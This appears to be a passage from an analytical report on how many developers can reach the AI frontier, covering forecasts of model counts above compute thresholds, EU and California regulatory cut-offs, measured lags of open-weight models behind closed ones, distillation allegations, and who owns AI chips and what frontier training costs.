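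Step 4 requires the size of the largest model. Kumar and Manning set this with a parameter called the "largest model share", the fraction of a year's training compute that goes into the largest run. A share of 50% leaves room for at most two developers to train at that scale in that year, while 5% leaves room for twenty. In 2020 GPT-3 took 46% of the compute in the database. Google's Minerva took 15% in 2022, and Gemini Ultra took about 37% in 2023. These shares leave room for two, six and two developers respectively, so there is no clear trend towards room for more developers.

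For 2025 to 2028, Kumar and Manning nevertheless gave more weight to low shares because they expected more developers to train at the largest scale, and they pointed to newcomers such as xAI, Inflection and Mistral. The middle of their distribution is about 16%, which leaves room for six developers at that scale. The entry of new developers is therefore an assumption of the forecast, not a result. When they gave every share between 5% and 50% the same weight, the median for 2028 fell from 165 models to 137 at the lower threshold and from 81 to 68 at the higher one.

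The steady 14 to 16 models a year near the top also follows from this parameter. Call the year's training compute *T* and the largest model's share *s*. The largest run is then *sT*. Models within a factor of ten of it share about 0.9*T*, and a typical one, in the middle of that band on a logarithmic scale, uses *sT*/√10. Their number is roughly

0.9*T* / (*sT*/√10) ≈ 2.8/*s*.

*T* cancels out, so the number of models near the frontier does not depend on how fast compute grows. With a share of 16%, the formula gives 18 models, close to the simulated median. That median stays flat because Kumar and Manning draw the share from the same range every year, so it is not evidence that the number of frontier developers would stay the same from 2028 to 2045. If rising costs pushed the share to 50%, the formula would give about six models a year.

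The largest model share is also a limited measure of who is able to compete, because it describes the runs that companies chose to make. If Google could afford a record run but trained a smaller model, the largest run's share would rise even though Google was as capable as before.

### How the forecast has done

The early counts fit the forecast well. The forecast rises from 23 models above 10²⁵ FLOP at the end of 2024 to 45 a year later, which implies about 34 in mid-2025, and Epoch AI found 33. At the higher threshold, Epoch AI found two models, while the same calculation gives between three and four. Both comparisons cover only a few months, and the missing estimates make it hard to check the forecast for the end of 2026, which is 77 models above the lower threshold and 24 above the higher one.

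Kumar and Manning also tested their model on 2020 to 2023, and its 90% intervals contained every observed count. They call this considerable evidence for the forecast, but it seems weaker because they had fitted the model to data that included those years. The observed number of AI models within a factor of ten of the largest training run was 7, 19, 16 and 11 in those four years, so a steady count of 15 would be a change from that pattern.

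The forecast of 165 models is consistent with either no new developers or many. If the twelve organisations on Epoch's list each released three more such models a year from mid-2025, there would be about 160 models by the end of 2028. If the ratio instead stayed at its mid-2025 level of almost three models per organisation, 165 models would mean 60 organisations.

Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) extended a similar projection to 2030. Its median of about 30 models above 10²⁶ FLOP at the start of 2027 is close to Kumar and Manning's 24. Epoch also set out two extreme scenarios:

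| Scenario | Cost of the largest training cluster in 2030 | Models within a factor of ten of the largest run in 2030 | Models above 10²⁶ FLOP by 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative | $30 billion | 3 | 61 |
| Median | $200 billion | 11 | 235 |
| Aggressive | $1 trillion | 56 | 528 |

In Epoch's conservative scenario, AI progress disappoints and only one or two developers keep investing at the top level. Slow progress, which would lengthen timelines, is thus paired with the fewest frontier developers. Caputo expected a stall to have the opposite effect by letting followers catch up and persuading investors to spread their money. Epoch's scenarios don't settle the disagreement, because its researchers chose the number of models near the top as an input instead of deriving it from investment. They also describe the historical trend in that number as weak. Even in the conservative scenario,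 dozens of models pass a fixed threshold that only one or two had passed when the projection came out.

### Newcomers since 2022

Four of the developers in the August table were founded in 2023, within months of Campos's post on AGI timelines, and Thinking Machines was founded in 2025. The four founded in 2023 have all come within five ECI points of the best model at the time.

| Developer | Closest approach to the best model | Gap then | Gap on 2 August 2026 |
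|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | July 2024, Mistral Large 2 | 2.5 points | 20.0 |
| DeepSeek | January 2025, DeepSeek-R1 | 3.0 | 8.1 |
| xAI | July 2025, Grok 4 | 0.6 | 8.6 |
| Moonshot | November 2025, Kimi K2 Thinking | 4.2 | 5.2 |
| Thinking Machines | July 2026, Inkling-Small | 12.3 | 12.3 |

Mistral came near the frontier about fifteen months after its founding, and Moonshot after about thirty-two. Three years has been long enough for a well-funded newcomer to get that close. But these companies started when a leading model cost around $100 million to train, and a company founded in 2026 would have to spend much more.

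From GPT-4's release in March 2023 to mid-September 2026, every top ECI score belonged to OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. xAI came closest to taking the lead from them. Grok 4's uncertainty range overlapped with that of the leading model, OpenAI's o3-pro, so xAI may have been ahead for the four weeks before GPT-5 came out.

So far this agrees with Campos's forecast that AGI before 2030 would come from an organisation already trying to build it. His ranking was less accurate, because it left out Anthropic, which led the index in August 2026. He gave China a 35% chance of catching up by 2035. Three Chinese companies are now within ten points of the leader, but none has led the index.

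He expected more companies, and he already looks right by his loose standard for who is in the race. He counted fewer than 15 in 2022. The table above lists 13 developers, and adding ByteDance, Huawei, Xiaomi, Amazon, Microsoft, Cohere and new laboratories such as Ineffable and AMI Labs brings the total past 20. That is still far below the 50 he found plausible by 2030, and more than half of the 20 are over ten points behind the leader or have no recent score.

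### Exits and mergers

Campos was right to be sceptical of the young laboratories he named. Three of the five lost their founders to a technology giant in 2024:

- Inflection's leaders and most of its staff moved to Microsoft, and the company turned to products for businesses.
- Adept's chief executive and part of its team joined Amazon, which licensed its technology.
- Character.AI's founders returned to Google, which also took a licence, and the company gave up training its own large models.

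Cohere stayed independent and built models mainly for business customers. Keen Technologies, founded by the game programmer John Carmack, has remained a small research group and hasn't released a large general-purpose model.

None of the three companies that lost their founders was formally bought, so a count of mergers would leave out all three exits. A count of registered companies would still include all three companies.

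Some developers leave the frontier without a deal. At the end of 2023, the Chinese company 01.AI had a model within ten points of the best one, closer than Meta's or Alibaba's. In early 2025 it stopped training very large models and began building products on DeepSeek's. Mistral has kept training models, but by August 2026 it was further behind than at any of the earlier dates. Of the five developers within ten points at the end of 2023, these two have dropped out, leaving OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

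A rich company can also recover after falling behind. Meta was 22 points behind at the end of 2025, after a disappointing Llama 4, but its Muse Spark models brought it within ten points by the following summer. The ten-point count gained two developers in those seven months, Meta and Alibaba, both of them established giants.

Mergers have so far changed who pays for frontier models more than how many organisations train them. SpaceX's purchase of xAI in February 2026 did not change the number of developers, because SpaceX had not been training frontier models. The six developers that were within ten points at the end of 2025 were all still separate from one another in August 2026.

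The number of smaller developers may be falling. Epoch AI's table includes models released by 21 organisations in 2023, but by only 13 in the first seven months of 2026. Part of this drop may come from which models Epoch chose to score. The drop would also be consistent with developers that were never close to the frontier starting to drop out.

### How many developers the laws reach

Regulators need a cut-off too, and most have chosen fixed ones. Under European Commission guidelines, a model that can generate language counts as general-purpose if it was trained with more than 10²³ FLOP, and its provider has basic duties such as publishing a summary of the training data. By May 2025, Epoch had found at least 324 models that were probably above that level. The stricter duties for "systemic risk" start at 10²⁵ FLOP, which twelve organisations had passed by mid-2025.

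Not all twelve are subject to the stricter duties. Kumar and Manning point out, for example, that the EU would not regulate a model available only in China. The count also excludes companies that modify someone else's model, though the law could apply to them. DeepSeek and Moonshot appear to be under the threshold on Epoch's estimates, but the Commission can designate a model as a systemic risk for other reasons.

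The European Commission gained the power to enforce these duties on 2 August 2026. It says most of the relevant providers have signed its voluntary code of practice. Meta refused to sign in 2025, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

A fixed threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP will apply to more developers every year, even if no new developers reach the frontier, because that much compute keeps getting cheaper. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that tens of models were expected to pass the threshold in the coming months. Experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update it, but the Commission had not committed to doing so.

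Some American states also set a threshold for company size. California's 2025 law applies to developers that have used more than 10²⁶ FLOP to train a model, and it places its strictest requirements only on those whose yearly revenue, including that of affiliated companies, exceeds $500 million. By Epoch's mid-2025 estimates, only xAI and Anthropic would have exceeded the compute threshold. The law was plainly meant to include OpenAI as well, so outside estimates are an unreliable way to identify the developers it covers.

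A revenue test exempts young laboratories until they have large sales, however capable their models are. It also treats a division of a large company differently from an independent company with an equally good model. Alibaba would meet the threshold through its shopping business alone, while Thinking Machines might stay below it for years. Chinese developers generally earn little from AI relative to their technical level. According to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*, the six leading Chinese firms together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic do.

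Kumar and Manning also consider a threshold set relative to the largest training run. They forecast that a rule covering every model whose training run was at least a tenth as large would apply to about 15 new models a year, a number a small agency could handle. But the agency would need to know the size of the largest run, and most developers no longer publish the size of their runs.

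## Measurements of how far followers are behind

Most of the growth in the number of frontier developers since 2024 has come from companies that trail the leader by several months. Estimates from 2026 mostly put the best open-weight models three to eight months behind the best closed models, whose weights their developers keep private. These estimates depend heavily on the test and who runs it. For Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, they ranged from two to seven months.

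Researchers mostly measure how far behind open-weight models are, because anyone can download and test them. Most of the strongest open-weight models come from Chinese companies, so the same figures often also serve as estimates of how far behind China is.

### From scores to months

Epoch AI measures the lag on its capabilities index (ECI) by looking back from the follower's score to the date when the leaders had that score. For 28 May 2026, the calculation goes like this:

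1. Find the best open-weight model available that day. It was Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, with 151.6 points.
2. List the record scores before then. OpenAI's GPT-5 had held the record with 150.0 points since August 2025, until Google's Gemini 3 Pro reached 153.5 on 18 November.
3. Find the last day on which the record was no higher than the follower's score. That was 17 November 2025.
4. Count the days in between. There are 192, or a little over six months.

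When Moonshot released Kimi K2.6 on 20 April, the same calculation gave a lag of five months. The lag then grows by a day every day until someone releases a better open model, so measurements made on release day understate how far behind followers usually are. Epoch AI avoids this by repeating the calculation for every day from 1 January to 28 May and averaging the results.

The scores are also uncertain. Epoch AI's range for Kimi K2.6 runs from 148 to 159 points. To allow for this, Epoch AI randomly resamples the benchmark results many times and recalculates the index each time. It counts a follower as caught up with an earlier leader if the follower scores higher in at least 5% of these samples. The average lag under this rule is four months. It rises to six months if the follower's main estimate has to be higher than the leader's.

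People usually quote the four-month figure, but it resolves uncertainty in followers' favor. The average capability gap over the same period was 8 points, with a 90% interval of 7 to 11. At 14 or 15 points a year, the frontier takes six to seven months to gain 8 points, which fits the stricter rule better.

In October 2025, Epoch AI reported that open models had lagged by an average of three months and 7 points since January 2023. The unrounded lag was 3.5 months, with a 90% interval of 1.1 to 5.3. The calculation averaged over index levels instead of days and could only include levels that an open model had already reached, so a long lag that was still growing would not have counted in full. The later increase from three months to four is therefore weak evidence that open models were falling further behind.

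All these figures are backward-looking. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 contrasts them with a forward-looking gap, which is the catch-up time in the mathematical models. Estimating that gap requires a forecast of the follower's chips, staff and progress.

### Estimates from GPT-3 to Kimi K3.1

The lag used to be longer. OpenAI described GPT-3 in May 2020, and Meta released OPT-175B, a model of the same size whose weights researchers could obtain, almost two years later, in May 2022. Ben Cottier studied in 2022 how other developers replicated GPT-3. In 2024 Epoch AI estimated that open models were about a year behind closed ones. On Epoch's later index, DeepSeek-V2 took about 14 months to catch up with GPT-4, but Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was level with the best closed model for a few weeks in the summer of 2024.

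The US and UK governments now publish their own measurements. CAISI, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, combines benchmarks, some of them private, from five domains. It measured the gap again in its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compares models on hacking tasks. Mozilla, the non-profit behind Firefox, fitted a trend to METR's data on task length, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. Two more recent figures come from Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* and Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026). Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* adds a test of reasoning about photographs of half-built IKEA furniture.

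| Date | Source | Measure | Models compared | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Epoch AI | ECI, average since January 2023 | Best open and best closed | 3.5 months |
| May 2026 | CAISI | Five domains combined | DeepSeek V4 Pro and GPT-5 | About 8 months |
| May 2026 | Epoch AI | ECI, average since January 2026 | Best open and best closed | 4 months (6 by the stricter rule) |
| July 2026 | CAISI | All domains combined | GLM-5.2 and GPT-5.2 | About 6 months |
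| July 2026 | CAISI | Hacking benchmarks | GLM-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 | About 4 months |
| July 2026 | UK AISI | Short hacking tasks | GLM-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| July 2026 | UK AISI | Attacks on simulated networks | GLM-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
| September 2026 | Mozilla, in Tom's Hardware | Length of tasks completed | Open and closed trends | 4.4 months |
| September 2026 | Epoch AI | Furniture assembly | Best open and best closed | About 7 months |
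| October 2026 | Barry | Epoch's index of hacking ability | GLM-5.3 and earlier closed models | 6–7 months |
| December 2026 | Raschka | Time to reach earlier frontier scores | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 93 days |
| December 2026 | Raschka | Time to reach earlier frontier scores | Amazon's Ergo | 177 days |

These figures don't form a trend, because few rows share the same test and method. UK AISI comes closest to a consistent comparison. In its internal tests of open models released between January and September 2025, the lag on hacking was six to ten months, so the July 2026 figure of four to seven months is probably a real improvement. But UK AISI warns that this result doesn't predict whether open models will match the jump that two closed models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, made in April 2026.

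Extrapolating from Mozilla's trend lines would be unreliable. Mozilla calculates that the length of task open models can complete doubles every 3.9 months, compared with 5.5 months for closed models. If both rates continued, open models would close a lag of 4.4 months in less than a year and then take the lead, but nothing else in the table suggests that this is about to happen.

The lag between leading developers and followers may rise and fall. SemiAnalysis' *Are Open Models Catching Up* divides the history of language models into the eras of early scaling, reasoning models and agents. In each era, a leading laboratory found a new method and pulled ahead, then others worked out what it had done and closed the gap. If so, an average over several years combines the wide gap at the start of an era with the narrow gap at the end. This pattern would also explain why, as Lambert (2026) describes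 in *Open models in perpetual catch-up*, a new open model sets off discussion every four to six months about how open models are closer to the frontier than ever.

### Why the estimates differ

The measured gap can depend heavily on the choice of test. Z.ai placed the coding ability of its model GLM-5.2 between that of Claude Opus 4.7, which was then two months old, and that of Opus 4.8. But on PortBench, a private CAISI test in which a model rewrites a program in another programming language, GLM-5.2 did significantly worse than Opus 4.6, which was more than four months old. Similarly, in the spring, DeepSeek V4 Pro was about two months behind on the benchmarks that DeepSeek chose to report, but eight months behind on CAISI's tests.

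Public benchmarks understate how far behind open models are. Across 17 benchmarks in the first half of 2026, open models were about four to six months behind when the questions were public and eight to ten months behind when they were private. A developer can accidentally train on a public benchmark's questions, or deliberately tune its model to raise the score. Epoch AI gives this as one reason its own estimate of the lag may be too low.

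Part of the difference might be an artefact of the testing. Testers often run open models through outside hosting companies to keep private questions away from the developers, and a badly configured host can lower the scores. OpenAI has also had access to some of the questions in FrontierMath, one of the private benchmarks, which could make closed models look better than they are. Neither problem applies to CAISI's result for GLM-5.2 on PortBench. CAISI wrote that test itself and ran the model on its own servers, after reproducing Z.ai's published results on two other benchmarks.

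Ceilings hide differences as well. The scores below are CAISI's, and GPT-5.5 came out less than two months before GLM-5.2.

| Benchmark | Subject | GLM-5.2 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OTIS-AIME 2025 | School competition mathematics | 98.6% | 100% |
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science | 91.4% | 95.5% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Repairing real software | 75.3% | 81.0% |
| PortBench (private) | Rewriting programs | 41.7% | 78.0% |
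| ExploitBench | Attacking a browser component | 21.4% | 40.7% |

GLM-5.2 would look nearly equal to the leader on a benchmark made up only of the mathematics problems, but on PortBench it scores little more than half as high as the leader. An index that includes many nearly solved benchmarks will therefore tend to show a small gap, as the equations for bounded measures predict.

CAISI tries to correct for difficulty with a method from school testing. The method gives each model an ability score and each question a difficulty score, and the difference between them determines the chance of a correct answer. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 points and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. Each additional 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten, so on a task that DeepSeek V4 Pro solves half the time, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93% of the time. Although DeepSeek V4 Pro was only eight months behind, the two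 models would be easy to tell apart on hard tasks.

The test harness, the software that gives a model its instructions and tools, can also affect the model's score. GLM-5.2 scored 5–10% lower on the mathematics benchmarks when CAISI left out a prompt that Z.ai recommends. UK AISI thinks it slightly underestimated the open models it tested because it made no special effort to maximise their performance.

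The testers also have interests in the results. Mozilla campaigns for open models, and its chief technology officer has described its report as partly advocacy. CAISI is part of the US Department of Commerce and has the job of helping secure American leadership in AI. However, it committed to its benchmarks before seeing DeepSeek's results, which limits its freedom to pick unflattering ones.

Moonshot's Kimi K3 shows how a good result on general benchmarks can mislead. In May 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that China was six to twelve months behind in the most dangerous hacking capabilities. Ten weeks later, Moonshot released Kimi K3, which rivalled the best American models on important general benchmarks. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) took this as a sign of how quickly an American lead can shrink, although Amodei's estimate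 was specifically about hacking.

The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), by two government testing bodies, measured hacking ability in particular. One test simulated an attack on a company network that has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the strongest American models. In another test, with 41 browser vulnerabilities, the strongest models gained full control of the target in 20 cases on average, while Kimi K3 never did. These results can't be converted into a lag in months, but they are more consistent with Amodei's estimate than with near-equality.

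### Models that nobody outside has tested

Every estimate in the table measures the lag from the date the leader released its model. If a leader uses a model internally for three months before release and a follower uses its own internally for only one, the real lag is two months longer than the measured one. Epoch AI also leaves out models without enough public results, and leading companies sometimes hold back their strongest models for safety or commercial reasons.

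In 2026, Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to selected organisations. The model scored 80% on PortBench, while Opus 4.8, which anyone could buy, scored 61%. Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *GLM-5.2 Is The New Best Open Model* that one could argue GLM-5.2 was four to seven months behind, but only by excluding Mythos-class models and counting from the date of public release. He also treats benchmark results as an upper limit on how good an open model is, because open models usually do worse at everything the benchmarks leave out.

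Unreleased models matter most for the question of who builds transformative AI first, because a company that automates AI research will do so internally, possibly months before any outsider can score the system on an index.

### Lags among the closed developers

The leading companies are much closer to one another than open models are to them. According to Epoch AI, the lead on the ECI changed hands 17 times from February 2024 to June 2026, and the median lead lasted about seven weeks. An open model that is four months behind is therefore two or three leading models behind.

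Google's brief leads were typical. Gemini 3 Pro took the lead on 18 November 2025 and lost it 23 days later to OpenAI's GPT-5.2. Gemini 3.1 Pro regained it on 19 February 2026 and lost it two weeks later to GPT-5.4 Pro. Some of these changes may be noise. For example, GPT-5.2 beat Gemini 3 Pro by 0.3 points, but the uncertainty range around each score is about ten points wide.

The lag calculation also works for followers with closed models. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, released on 16 April 2026, scored 156.2 points, just below the score Gemini 3.1 Pro had reached eight weeks earlier. Meta's Muse Spark, released on 8 April with 155.1 points, was about nine weeks behind. Kimi K2.6, released the same month, was five months behind. Anthropic's eight-week lag applies only to models on general sale, because the company already had Mythos Preview.

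A seven-week lead is shorter than the time it takes to train a model, which Epoch AI puts at around three months for a company that already knows what to do. The companies that take turns leading therefore can't mainly be copying each other's latest release. They must have been working on similar improvements at the same time, each with enough chips to carry them out. This is strong evidence that several companies could have reached the current frontier first, but it provides little evidence about whether a company with a tenth of their chips could have.

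### More than cheaper training

The formula for a follower with a fixed budget, lag = ln *R* / ln *g*, can also be run backwards. If a dollar buys 3.92 times as much effective compute each year, a follower that lags by four months should be spending only a little less than the leader:

*R* = 3.92^(4/12) ≈ 1.6

The real difference in resources is much larger. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that in 2025, Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai combined. The table below gives the spending ratio that each lag implies, and how fast efficiency would have to improve if the true ratio were ten.

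| Lag | Implied spending ratio if efficiency grows 3.92-fold a year | Yearly efficiency growth needed for a ratio of ten |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 1.6 | 1,000-fold |
| 6 months | 2.0 | 100-fold |
| 8 months | 2.5 | 32-fold |
| 10 months | 3.1 | 16-fold |

One explanation is that the four-month figure understates the lag. If the lag is eight to ten months, as private benchmarks suggest, the required efficiency growth falls from 1,000-fold a year to between 16- and 32-fold. That is still far above 3.92-fold, so a better measure of the lag explains much of the discrepancy but not all of it.

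Another possibility is that the training compute needed to reach a fixed capability falls faster than the formula assumes. Estimates of the decline range from about threefold to sixtyfold a year. At threefold, a tenfold difference in spending produces a lag of just over two years. At sixtyfold, it produces a lag of under seven months, which is close to what CAISI measures.

DeepSeek V4 Pro allows a rough check. CAISI found that it performed about as well as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight and a half months earlier. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek used 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train it and that OpenAI used 6.6 × 10²⁵ for GPT-5, or 6.8 times as much. That is a 6.8-fold saving in eight and a half months, or about 15-fold a year. Efficiency growth of 3.92-fold a year would have saved only a factor of 2.6 over the same period, which leaves another factor of 2.6 unexplained. However, the GPT-5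 estimate is speculative and could be wrong by much more than a factor of 2.6.

High estimates of catch-up efficiency show that followers needed much less compute, but not why. The fifteenfold and sixtyfold estimates already include any compute a follower saved by training on the leader's outputs.

Epoch AI considers three ways for a developer with a tenth of the leaders' compute to compensate. It could invent better methods than the leaders use, copy their methods, or train on their models' outputs.

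Invention seems the least likely. Testing new methods takes a lot of compute, which these companies lack, although the shortage of chips does push researchers towards methods that use less compute, and DeepSeek has produced several. Early-career researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic also earn roughly twice as much as those at DeepSeek, after adjusting for living costs. Modern large language models, scaling laws and reasoning models all came from OpenAI or Google.

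Followers have sometimes copied a leader's advance within months. A small academic team built RoseTTAFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, within seven months of DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 and before DeepMind published the details. RoseTTAFold scored 80 on a measure on which AlphaFold 2 scored 90. After OpenAI showed its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024, several other developers had reasoning models within months. One of these, DeepSeek's R1, may have needed only a tenth of o1's training compute.

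Knowing that a method works saves a follower from testing alternatives that don't. Yet MiniMax and Z.ai still spend much more on experiments than on final training runs, so copying can't have replaced most of their research. The leaders can also copy, and open models make that easy. Epoch AI doubts that copying gives followers enough advantage to offset a tenfold difference in compute.

### Distillation

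Distillation favours the follower more clearly, because a developer has much to gain from a rival's outputs only when the rival's model is stronger. Epoch AI guesses, from evidence it calls patchy, that distillation can reduce the compute a developer needs several-fold, but probably not tenfold.

The best-documented case is DeepSeek's own distillation of R1 into smaller student models, which used about 800,000 examples, or some 4 billion tokens. R1 uses 37 billion parameters for each token. A student with 32 billion parameters scored 72.6% on AIME, a mathematics competition for strong school pupils, compared with R1's 79.8%. A student with 1.5 billion parameters scored 28.9% on AIME but 83.9% on an easier mathematics test. Very small students can therefore score well on one benchmark after losing most of the original model's ability on another.

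It is harder to establish whether Chinese developers have distilled American models on a large scale, because most of the evidence comes from their competitors. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of training on Claude's outputs, and alleges that MiniMax had at least 10 million exchanges with Claude. If each was about 10,000 tokens long, that would be 100 billion tokens, 25 times as much as DeepSeek used to train its student models. Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models, thinks that much text could meaningfully improve the later stages of a model's training.

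Google also alleges that someone prompted Gemini more than 100,000 times to learn how it reasons, according to Fast Company Middle East. At the same length per exchange as in the MiniMax case, that would be about a billion tokens, a hundredth of the MiniMax total. Some of the alleged amounts are probably too small to explain a model's overall performance.

DeepSeek has denied a similar accusation that OpenAI made in 2025. While *Nature* was reviewing its paper on R1, DeepSeek told the referees that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models. It acknowledged that the underlying model was trained on web pages that include some text written by other AI systems. Outsiders can't easily check either account.

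Some analysts look for signs of distillation in models' writing, since a model trained on another model's outputs tends to pick up the words that model uses most. On this evidence, DeepSeek might have switched from training on OpenAI's outputs to training on Gemini's. Epoch AI is unsure how much weight to give this evidence and mentions similar rumours that Anthropic has trained on text from DeepSeek. Mowshowitz states as fact that GLM-5.2 is distilled from Claude.

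Kimi K3's weakness at hacking might be another sign of distillation, which The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests as a possible reason for it. The public versions of the leading American models have safeguards against hacking requests, so a company that trained on their outputs would get few examples of successful attacks. GLM-5.2 doesn't fit this explanation. Mowshowitz believes it was distilled too, but by CAISI's measurements it was closer to the frontier on hacking than overall.

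Even a follower that successfully distills a leader's model, by training on its outputs, needs practice environments and a lot of compute for reinforcement learning, which is the main way developers train models to reason and act over many steps. Followers also can't distill a leader's best model if the leader reserves it for its own staff and a few customers.

### Following and going first

A four-month lag doesn't measure how long the follower would have taken by itself. The developers that followed o1 knew that a reasoning model was possible and roughly what it could do. If OpenAI and Google had not existed, these developers might have needed years to find the method or might have found it just as quickly, and the measured lag is compatible with both possibilities.

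Some evidence suggests that followers can make progress independently of the leader. The leaderboard study discussed earlier found no sign that a stronger leading model leads to a stronger next model from a follower. However, no developer of open-weight models has held the lead on the ECI since GPT-4. Llama 3.1 405B matched the leading model in 2024, but within two months OpenAI moved ahead again with a new method.

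A short lag matters more when a model only needs to reach a fixed level of ability to do harm. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 could build working attacks, for roughly $1,000 each, from security fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet delivered to Firefox users. GLM-5.3 was then six to seven months behind the frontier in hacking, but the existence of better models doesn't protect people with unpatched browsers.

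The lag is longer for people who want to run a model on their own machines. Kimi K3's weights take up 1.56 terabytes, and Mozilla lists at least 64 AI chips for running it. The best open model that fits on a single chip scored 23 points below the leader on the index that Mozilla used, while the best open model of any size was only three points below. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough for a consumer graphics card matched frontier performance within a year. So a capability reaches a few dozen well-equipped organisations after perhaps half a year, and ordinary computer owners some months after that.

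These measurements don't indicate that the lag will shrink simply because transformative AI takes longer to arrive. If SemiAnalysis is right about cycles, the lag depends on how recently a leader found a new method. Followers would then be close behind if transformative AI came from years of refining familiar methods, whether it arrived in 2028 or 2045, but they would be at their furthest behind in the cycle if it came from a new method.

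## Who holds the chips and the money, and for how long

Finding a new method takes many experiments, which require chips. At the end of 2025, five American companies owned about 71% of the world's AI computing power. OpenAI and Anthropic rented nearly all the computing power they used. If transformative AI arrives in 2028, today's owners and chipmakers will probably supply the hardware. By 2045, the owners, the factories and the export rules could all be different.

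### Owners

The five companies are the largest hyperscalers, or cloud and data-centre companies: Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle. Epoch AI estimates that their combined share rose from 63% in early 2024 to 71% at the end of 2025. Its newsletter gives a rise from about 60% to about two-thirds but refers to the same dataset, so these are probably two versions of one estimate. The increase is seven or eight points in either version.

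The unit is the H100-equivalent, which compares a chip's peak speed with that of Nvidia's H100. Google's TPUv7, which can do 2.3 times as many operations per second, counts as 2.3 H100s. The measure ignores memory and software, so it is only a rough guide to what a chip can do in practice.

Companies rarely disclose how many chips they buy, so Epoch AI estimates this by dividing chipmakers' revenue among their customers. Nvidia says that its four or five largest customers provide about half of its data-centre revenue, and Epoch uses analysts' estimates to split that half among them. It then credits Google and Amazon with all the chips they each design, which is why the hyperscalers' share of all computing power is much larger than their share of Nvidia's sales.

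Google owns the most compute, about 5 million H100-equivalents, or a quarter of all the compute sold since 2022. Around three-quarters of that comes from chips it designed itself, so it depends less on Nvidia than the others do. Chinese companies together own just over 5%, less than any one of the leading American hyperscalers, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026).

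The hyperscalers' share may not keep rising. In the quarter ending in January 2026, Nvidia's other customers increased their purchases faster than the hyperscalers did. The total leaves out smuggled chips, but adding the median estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents would only lower the hyperscalers' share from 71% to about 69%.

### Users

The developers that use the most compute do not always own it. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much compute each of five developers used for research, training and serving customers in December 2025.

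| Developer | H100-equivalents | 90% range | Main source of chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | Rented |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | Parent company |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | Rented |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | Parent company |
| xAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | Own data centres |

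The medians for the five developers add up to 6.1 million H100-equivalents. Chipmakers had sold about 20 million by then, but new chips take time to install. If installation takes three months, 16 million were running and the five developers used 38% of them. If it takes six months, 12 million were running and they used about half. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) concludes that their share was probably under half. Much of the rest probably runs smaller developers' models and other systems, such as those that choose which advertisements people see.

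The estimate for OpenAI is the most reliable, because OpenAI has disclosed its total power capacity. A separate calculation from its cloud spending gives almost the same number. The estimate for Anthropic depends mainly on a memo that its competitor OpenAI wrote for investors. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) notes that Anthropic spent only about 42% as much as OpenAI on cloud compute in 2025, although the table lists it as having 68% as many H100-equivalents. Cheaper chips or rapid growth late in the year could explain the difference.

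A developer can reach the frontier without building a data centre if another company, even a rival, will rent it chips. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of xAI's Colossus 1 and part of Colossus 2 for up to $15 billion a year. Google also rents chips to Anthropic, and DeepMind uses only about a third of the chips Google owns. If Google decided that AGI was close, it could give DeepMind more of those chips once its contracts allowed, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic have no such reserve.

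### The price of a frontier model

Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models*, estimated the cost of the final training run for 41 models, each of which was among the ten largest by compute when it came out. They counted energy and the value that the hardware lost during the run. Costs had grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016, with a 90% range of 2.0 to 2.9. The most expensive run was GPT-4's, at $40 million. Extending the trend from GPT-4's release in March 2023 to the start of 2027 gives

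$40 million × 2.4³·⁸ ≈ $1.1 billion.

The ends of the range give $0.6 billion and $2.3 billion. Cottier and colleagues concluded that only the best-funded organisations would be able to pay for frontier models.

A developer without its own chips has to pay more to train a model. Buying the hardware that trained GPT-4 would have cost about $800 million, 20 times the cost of the run, although the buyer could keep using it afterwards. Training runs at public cloud prices cost only about twice as much as the estimates based on hardware wear, so access to rented chips makes it far easier to enter. The final run is only part of the cost of development. Experiments and failed attempts bring the total compute to between 1.2 and 4 times that of the final run, and staff accounted for 29–49% of development costs for the four models that Cottier and colleagues studied most closely.

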